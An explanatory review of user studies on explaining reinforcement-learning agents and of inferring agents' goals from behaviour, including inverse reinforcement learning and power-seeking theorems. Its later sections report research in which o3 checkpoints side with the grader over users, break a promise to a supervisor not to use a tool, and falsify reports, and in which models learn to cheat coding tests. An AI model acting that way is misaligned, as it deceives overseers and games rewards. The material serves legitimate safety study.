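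Prediction tasks can also be too easy. Anyone who has watched the delivery robot for ten minutes knows that it docks when its battery is low, so nearly everybody would predict this correctly with or without an explanation. A better question is what the robot should do if charging took three steps instead of one. It should stop docking, and somebody who understands the trade-off between slow deliveries now and normal ones later might work this out.

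Other prediction tasks are too hard. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict four of an agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. Eight groups saw different combinations of three charts of the agent's scores, or no charts. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Blind guessing would give about three correct answers out of 86. Because nearly everybody was wrong or nearly everybody was right on each prediction, the groups had little room to differ, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

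The researchers propose giving partial credit for wrong predictions, based on the value the agent assigns to each action. If the agent takes action a and the participant predicted b, the error is the value of a minus the value of b. Another version counts how many places b is below a in the agent's ranking. When the researchers turned these ranks into school grades, most participants did well on the second and third predictions, so their wrong guesses were mostly moves that the agent also rated highly.

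Partial credit based on values can understate how much a person has misunderstood. For the delivery robot, predicting slow delivery on a low battery gives an error of 0.24, while predicting docking on a full battery gives an error of 1.38. But the person who makes the smaller error may not know that the robot ever recharges.

### Satisfaction and trust

Most studies also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent. These ratings are useful because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but the ratings don't measure understanding.

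*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared actionable explanations, which were meant to help people make better choices, with placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information. A control group received no explanations. The actionable group made the smallest errors and improved the most between practice and test, while the placebic group made the largest errors and improved the least. Yet these two groups were about equally satisfied with their agents.

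*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a system that lets users request clips of particular behaviour. Users rated it as effective, although some struggled with the many options and with phrasing their requests. This feedback can guide the design of the interface, but people can find a tool effective and still misunderstand the agent.

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Suppose the delivery robot makes 90 good decisions out of 100, and a manager who can't tell good decisions from bad ones approves 80% of them all. If an explanation raises approval to 95% without helping the manager tell them apart, the manager will approve on average 85.5 good decisions instead of 72, but also 9.5 bad ones instead of 8. *ReShap* describes its rating task as a test of trust calibration, but people only rate how much they trust the original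 and the simplified policy. To measure calibration, researchers would also need to know how often each policy deserved that trust.

### Reward bars, saliency maps and clips

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank, which had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. Reward bars showed the agent's value for each target, split into six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. Saliency maps highlighted the parts of the game that most affected those values. One group saw the bars, one the maps, one both and one neither. At the end, each participant described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

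Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one study in 200. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than people who didn't see the bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). The result for the bars doesn't prove that they help on their own, because many of the people who saw them also saw the maps.

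The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It had learned its values while still taking random exploratory actions, so the values included penalties for attacking its own side, which it almost never did after training. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so the probability of this happening by chance is roughly 1 in 250.

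The explanations didn't consistently improve predictions. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three other decision points, those given both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

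Anderson and colleagues told participants that the bars showed the agent's prediction of its future score. But the agent's discount factor was 0.9, so the bars showed a reward three decisions away at only 73% of its size. This error is modest in rounds of three or four decisions but would matter more in a longer task.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked whether policy summaries add anything to reward bars. They trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw either important scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen scenes, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised. The motorway study had 127 participants, and a Pacman study had 159.

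Reward bars improved people's answers in both games. Important scenes helped in Pacman when there were no bars, but adding them to the bars did not significantly improve the answers overall in either game. Adding them may still help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that got a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars and important scenes were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and random scenes. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

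Septon and colleagues point out that the task suited the bars, because the bars show fairly directly which reward weighs more. The task also couldn't show whether the bars were accurate forecasts. The agents learned with HRA, so the bars can include rewards that the agent will never collect, but people can still use them to rank the agent's priorities correctly.

Amitai and colleagues used the same motorway to test their side-by-side clips of what the agent did and what it might have done. In their first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. People who saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour got 31% of the answers right, compared with 42% for the clips, 45% for reward bars, and 64% for clips and bars together. In a second study, 49 people used all three of the clips, the bars and the combination, and scored 40% with the clips, 48% with the bars and 63% with both. They always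 saw the combination last, so practice may have raised that score, but it can't explain the result of the first study.

The participants' opinions didn't match their scores. In the first study, the group with only a summary had the fewest right answers but the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7), although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In the second, 57% ranked the clips first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me".

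### World models, language models and teams

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explain an unwanted action by showing what needed to be different for the agent to act as the user wanted. A world model is a learned model of how actions change the state. The researchers trained a second world model that runs backwards in time to generate a picture of the situation the agent had expected.

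Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen where somebody had moved, removed or blocked an object. The control group of 33 saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 also saw a picture beside each snapshot showing what the agent had expected. People with the pictures chose the right cause from 16 possible answers 65% of the time, compared with 27% in the control group. They took about as long as the control group and reported less mental effort. The pictures helped most when an essential object had been moved, raising the success rate from 33% to 86%. When the missing object wasn't essential, the rate rose only from 3% to 27%.

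This is a large effect, but the pictures make the task much like a spot-the-difference puzzle. The researchers had also trained the agent on a single fixed layout so that simple changes would make it fail. People who saw the pictures reported significantly more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it fail four times. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could rearrange the surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but they didn't test this.

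Language models can turn an agent's behaviour into ordinary sentences. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted a decision tree to the behaviour of simulated rescue robots. They gave a language model the branch of the tree that led to the current action and asked it to explain that action. They had 29 people predict a robot's next action, read an explanation and predict again.

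The odds of a right prediction were 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, enough to raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. They were 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the robot's behaviour instead of from the tree. These ratios suggest that the example-based explanations were worse than none, yet participants liked them about as much as the tree-based ones. In interviews, some said they knew that such an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy, but accepted it because it could have been true of another robot.

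Some of the explanations contained hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as facts. The hallucinations had no significant effect on people's predictions, and participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained them. But the evidence is weak because the study was small. The odds of labelling an explanation as false were 1.6 times as high when it was false, but given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should prevent hallucinations instead of relying on users to notice them. This advice seems sensible even if the effect on predictions is small, since a false reason can mislead people about more than the next action.

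*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams of robots that each see only their own surroundings. Its summaries show which robots do each task and which tasks must come first. Twenty people correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions with these summaries and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each robot. Participants learned their scores before giving ratings, but still rated the new summaries significantly higher than the flowcharts on only one of seven scales.

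In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions like "When do these robots do this task?" and then predicted what the team would do. The new answers distinguished conditions that must hold from conditions that may be needed. People made far more correct predictions with them than with answers that merged a separate explanation for each robot, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, and rated them higher on all seven scales. The comparison favours the new method because the merged answers left out uncertain conditions, which people may have needed to know. Neither study had a group without explanations.

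### Working with an agent in real time

Most of these studies let people think before they answered. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people instead worked alongside an agent. They tended to perform worse with explanations, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.151). They didn't report more mental effort, so the paper suggests that the explanations interfered with smooth teamwork. It also suggests that audio explanations helped people adapt faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

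With so few participants, the study probably wouldn't have detected a benefit smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. It therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless during teamwork, but it is a reason to test them there before assuming they help.

The studies differ too much in their tasks to average their results:

| Study | Sample | Task | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | watch a tank choose targets | graded description of the agent | bars helped (p = 0.012); maps less certain (p = 0.086) |
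| Septon and colleagues | 127 and 159 | compare drivers or Pacman players | ranking of preferences | bars helped; adding summaries brought no overall gain |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 | compare drivers | ranking of preferences | 64% and 63% with clips and bars; 40–48% with either alone |
| Koujalgi and colleagues | 86 | watch a board game | next move, right or wrong | no significant difference |
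| Singh and colleagues | 70 | watch an agent fail | cause of the failure | 65% against 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 29 | watch rescue robots | next action | odds 4 times as high as without an explanation |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 | study a team's plan | questions about the plan | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 |
| Boggess and colleagues, answers | 21 | read answers about a team | predictions | 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations better |
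| *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* | 38 | work with an agent | performance | no significant gain (p = 0.151) |

### From small games to deployed systems

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to deployed systems. Most participants were new to the agent and spent at most two hours with it. The agents usually had only a few actions, and the researchers had often built in the preference or fault that people were supposed to find. A building manager who sees the same robot for months may need no help with its routine behaviour. Explanations would matter most for rare failures, which these studies mostly didn't cover.

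The gap between satisfaction and understanding is more likely to carry over, since it appeared with several kinds of explanation and in different games. The two sometimes rise together, as they did in the coffee study, but a designer can't count on this. It also seems likely that an explanation helps most when it contains the information a particular question requires, and that extra information can hinder people who are in a hurry.

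Researchers have also tested some explanation methods more than others. Saulières notes that the field under-represents explanations of what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. The coffee study is one of the few tests of such explanations covered here, and its results are a good reason to try more. Saulières also finds no agreed way to classify explanation methods, which makes it harder to combine results from different studies.

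Researchers could test the delivery robot's explanations in real buildings for a few months. Half the managers, chosen at random, would receive explanations, and every manager would be able to override the robot. The researchers would give a few robots worn batteries, so that they kept returning to the dock without charging. They would then record how quickly each manager noticed the problem, how often managers overrode good decisions, and how many parcels arrived. They could also ask about satisfaction, but a manager can like the explanations without understanding the robot well enough to notice that it is stuck.

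## Inferring what an agent is after from its behaviour

A building manager who isn't told why the delivery robot behaves as it does will usually make up an explanation. After watching it return to its dock every few deliveries, the manager may decide that it likes a full battery, or that it is lazy. In both cases, the manager infers a goal that would make the robot's behaviour sensible.

### How people guess at goals

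Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, modelled people's guesses about an agent's goal as planning in reverse. Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each one was to be its target. The model solved the maze as an MDP for each goal, with a penalty for every step. It assumed that the figure usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, making an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β means fewer errors. It then used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each goal from the observed steps.

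The same calculation works for the delivery robot. Suppose an observer knows the rewards but not whether γ is 0.9 or 0.6, and thinks both equally likely. When the battery is low, docking is better than slow delivery by 0.24 if γ is 0.9 and worse by 0.14 if γ is 0.6. With β = 5, the robot would dock 77% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second. Seeing it dock once raises the probability that γ is 0.9 to 70%, and seeing it dock three times raises that probability to 93%.

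In the first maze experiment, the best version of the model allowed the figure to change its goal, and it correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.95. A version with a single fixed goal did clearly worse because it couldn't account for a figure that turned round halfway. These results suggest that people expect others to act more or less efficiently, though they don't prove that anybody solves an MDP in their head. The participants' task was also made easier by having only three goals to choose from.

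### Many rewards, one policy

Without a list of goals, the observer has to consider every possible reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that, for a known MDP, these reward functions are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, and that there are usually far too many solutions.

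All of these rewards for a policy π fit one formula. Choose any number V(s) for each state, and any loss L(s, a) that is zero for the action π takes and zero or more for the others. Then set

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a)

Moving the middle term to the left gives r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = V(s) − L(s, a). The largest value of the right-hand side over actions is V(s), and π's action attains it, so V solves the Bellman optimality equation and π is optimal. Conversely, any reward that makes π optimal can be written using the formula by taking V = V∗ and L(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a).

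Each of these rewards therefore makes it optimal for the robot to deliver when charged and dock when low:

| Reward | γ | Deliver when charged | Dock when charged | Deliver slowly when low | Dock when low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| zero | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rescaled | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| shaped | 0.9 | 1.45 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| different discount | 0.5 | 7.24 | 5.52 | 5.97 | 5.52 |
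| hatred of slow delivery | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The zero reward makes V and L zero, so every policy is optimal. Rescaling multiplies both by ten. Potential-based shaping changes V but not L. In the last row, only one loss is larger. The robot has four rewards, and the formula has four free numbers, two of which can take any value and two of which can't be negative. Watching the robot's choices in both states forever would reveal only that those last two numbers aren't negative.

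Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If we apply this to the robot's four rewards, limit them to between −2 and 2 and keep the penalty small, we get +2 for each action the robot takes and −2 for each action it doesn't, which just restates the robot's behaviour as a reward.

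The observer also has to assume that the robot plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, point out that an agent which always picks the worst action under the opposite reward behaves exactly like one which always picks the best action under the original reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the first agent, since it is about as simple to describe as the second.

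### What narrows the choice

The observer learns more if the robot sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(Q∗), it docks on a low battery 56% of the time and delivers on a full one 80% of the time. The observer can convert these percentages into gaps in Q∗ of 0.24 and 1.38, which gives the losses L and leaves only V unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves this in general and works out the remaining ambiguity for several other kinds of data. For a noisy agent of this type with a known β and γ, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. Neither changes which policy is best in the same environment, so an observer who only wants to train a second robot for the same building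 can ignore both.

Another kind of data comes from asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each answer depends on the difference in total reward. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that with a single objective such comparisons determine total reward up to an added constant. For trajectories from the same start, shaping can add such a constant, which the comparisons can't detect. The ambiguity is worse with several objectives. Drago and colleagues let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer, and treat this answer as information about a conflict rather than discarding it. They prove that, once this answer is allowed, no model with the properties they want can have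 a convex loss function, so a learner may settle on a poor fit.

People's answers may also mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, this often happens in rewards that people write or teach. For example, a manager who prefers clips of the robot docking may teach it a bonus for docking, which can make the robot stay at the dock permanently.

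Watching the same agent in several environments removes more of the ambiguity about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a noisy agent's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

An agent that makes no mistakes also gives more away when it moves. Suppose docking earns the same in both states. Adding a constant to every reward or rescaling them all changes no decision, so we can set docking to 0 and normal delivery to 2. Let c be the unknown reward for slow delivery. If a delivery leaves the battery charged with probability p, the robot should dock when low if

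2/c − 1/γ > 1 − p

for positive c. In the usual building, with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, docking shows only that c is below 1.24. Now move the robot to a building with p = 0.2, where it still docks, and to one with p = 0, where it doesn't. This puts c between 0.95 and 1.05.

But that answer depends on knowing γ. An observer who assumed γ = 0.6 would find c between 0.75 and 0.81 and see no sign of a mistake. Visiting more buildings of this kind wouldn't help, because varying p only tests the combination 2/c − 1/γ. A robot with γ = 0.6 and c = 0.78 behaves almost identically at every p. To tell the two apart, the observer has to change something else. If charging takes two steps and deliveries never drain the battery, the patient robot docks when low (16.2 against 10) and the impatient one doesn't (1.80 against 1.95). Skalse and Abate proved in a 2023 paper on misspecification that the standard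 methods of inverse reinforcement learning aren't robust to a wrong discount factor, so the observer needs separate evidence about γ.

### Behaviour that most rewards recommend

Some behaviour is weak evidence about an agent's reward because nearly any reward would produce it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised this as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

An agent at a fork can go left to room A, where it stays forever, or right to a hallway, from which it can enter room B or room C and stay there. When γ is close to 1, only the final room matters, so the agent goes left only if A has the highest reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. When γ is close to 0, only the next place matters, so the agent compares room A with the hallway. Going right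 is then optimal in only one of the two ways to assign two different rewards to them.

The general result compares the long-run outcomes that two actions leave open. If the first action's outcomes include a copy of the second's plus others, the first is optimal for most rewards when γ is close enough to 1. "Most" means that if any reward function's values are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting reward functions favour the action with more options. Being switched off or destroyed usually leaves a single outcome, so for most rewards an optimal agent avoids it.

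The theorem doesn't apply to the delivery robot's docking, because the robot can always get from either battery state to the other. It does apply if there is a staircase that would wreck the robot. Staying off the stairs is optimal under most rewards, so a manager who sees the robot avoid them learns almost nothing about what it is after.

The result assumes that the environment is a finite MDP, the reward depends on the state, and the policy is optimal. The count also gives equal weight to rewards that no designer would write, such as one for lying at the foot of the stairs. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the tendency can vanish, because an agent stuck in room A can still produce as many different sequences of button presses as one in B or C.

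The most relevant objection for real systems is that trained agents need not be optimal for any simple reward. A robot that tries slow delivery first and never explores isn't optimal for the reward it learned from, and a large neural network may be exactly optimal only for a reward that lists its actions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result to decision procedures that aren't optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. Whether a given training process meets this condition has to be checked case by case. So although the theorem is good evidence about what optimal planning favours, it is much weaker evidence about what a particular trained model will do.

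### The training reward and the learned goal

Inverse reinforcement learning can be useful even to a designer who knows an agent's training reward. That reward selected the agent's behaviour, but the agent may be pursuing something else that coincided with it during training. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin.

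It is unclear how often a trained agent's goal will match the reward it was trained on. Value iteration visits every state, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects the whole table of values. A learning agent updates only on what it has tried, so a reward it never collects doesn't affect what it learns. However, training keeps whatever scores well, and a strategy of working out what scores well and doing it will score well almost everywhere.

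Abel and Ho describe an old psychological test for telling a goal from a habit. A rat learns a route to water, and then the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was after the water, but if it keeps going, it has a habit. The delivery robot could be tested the same way by making normal deliveries earn nothing. Before that change, an observer could not tell a robot that plans from its table of rewards from one that runs on frozen Q values. Afterwards, the planning robot will switch to slow deliveries as soon as someone updates its table, while the other will keep docking and delivering as before.

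### Testing a language model for reward-seeking

A language model that does what its users want and one that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the users and the grader agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what the model believes about the grader.

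Putting the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. So the researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader prefers and never how models behave. Changing only the belief about the grader wasn't enough, because a model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers a style and that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy used the style.

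They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. For three harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

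A second experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

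*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* checks the method on models with a known bias. The researchers trained separate copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

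The paper also shows that reading a model's reasoning isn't a sufficient test. On evaluations designed to tempt them, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

All the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the growth with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. Olmo may not seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up. For now it seems fair to say that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but that nobody knows how often.

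### Why one trait spreads and another doesn't

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures behind such changes. Researchers could use these numbers to compare and test today's mostly qualitative arguments about what training favours.

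*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. The equation splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and changes in the trait as it is passed on. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some habit, and those answers are right 60% of the time while the others are right 50% of the time. If an update weights every answer by its score, the habit's share rises to 0.12/0.52, or 23%, even if the habit caused none of the right answers.

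In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school maths and measured features of its internal activity at one layer. They changed only later layers, so the features themselves stayed fixed and their levels could shift only through selection. The reward depended only on whether answers were correct, yet the levels did shift, and the equation's predictions closely tracked the cumulative change over 20 updates.

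*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the push that a behaviour gets from each batch as proportional to its frequency times its average advantage in reward. A behaviour in 1% of responses therefore needs ten times the advantage of one in 10% to get the same push. The report found that frequency and advantage together predict what reinforcement learning will do to a behaviour better than its starting frequency alone.

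Reward-seeking involves thinking about the grader, which can help in every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only there. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even if it starts out very rare. This is a hypothesis with a mathematical illustration, and real training could differ.

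Reward is also only one of the things such a model might be after. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training equally well. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it so that training won't change its other goals. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in inverse reinforcement learning, but between motives rather than reward values. There may also be no single motive to find. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' score-chasing as still somewhat incoherent.

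### When "it maximises R" explains something

Any deterministic policy maximises some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy chooses in each state and 0 for any other action. Saying that an agent maximises a reward can therefore explain its behaviour or merely redescribe it, and a few rules help to tell which.

- If the agent calculates its actions from R, the phrase is simply true. The aircraft collision table minimises expected cost because engineers computed it that way. What remains open is whether the costs are the right ones.
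- If somebody inferred R from behaviour, ask what R rules out. Four rewards fitted to the robot's two choices rule out nothing.
- Use R to predict behaviour in a situation that played no part in choosing it, and write the prediction down first. A building with slower charging is a better test than another month in the old one.
- Change something that matters only to an agent that pursues R, such as whether deliveries still pay or what the agent believes about its grader. If its behaviour stays the same, "habit" is the better word.
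- State γ and the assumed error rate along with R, since the evidence bears only on the three together.
- Check how many other rewards predict the same thing. Staying off the stairs supports almost all of them.
- Keep "we trained it on R" apart from "it pursues R". The first explains where the behaviour came from, and it can be true when the second is false.

By these rules, "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" counts as an explanation of the late o3 version's broken promises, because it predicts opposite behaviour from two copies of the same model, which the researchers observed. "It maximises reward" would claim more than they showed. The copy that believed the grader rewards finishing still kept its promise 13% of the time, and nobody has tested whether the explanation holds for tasks that take days.
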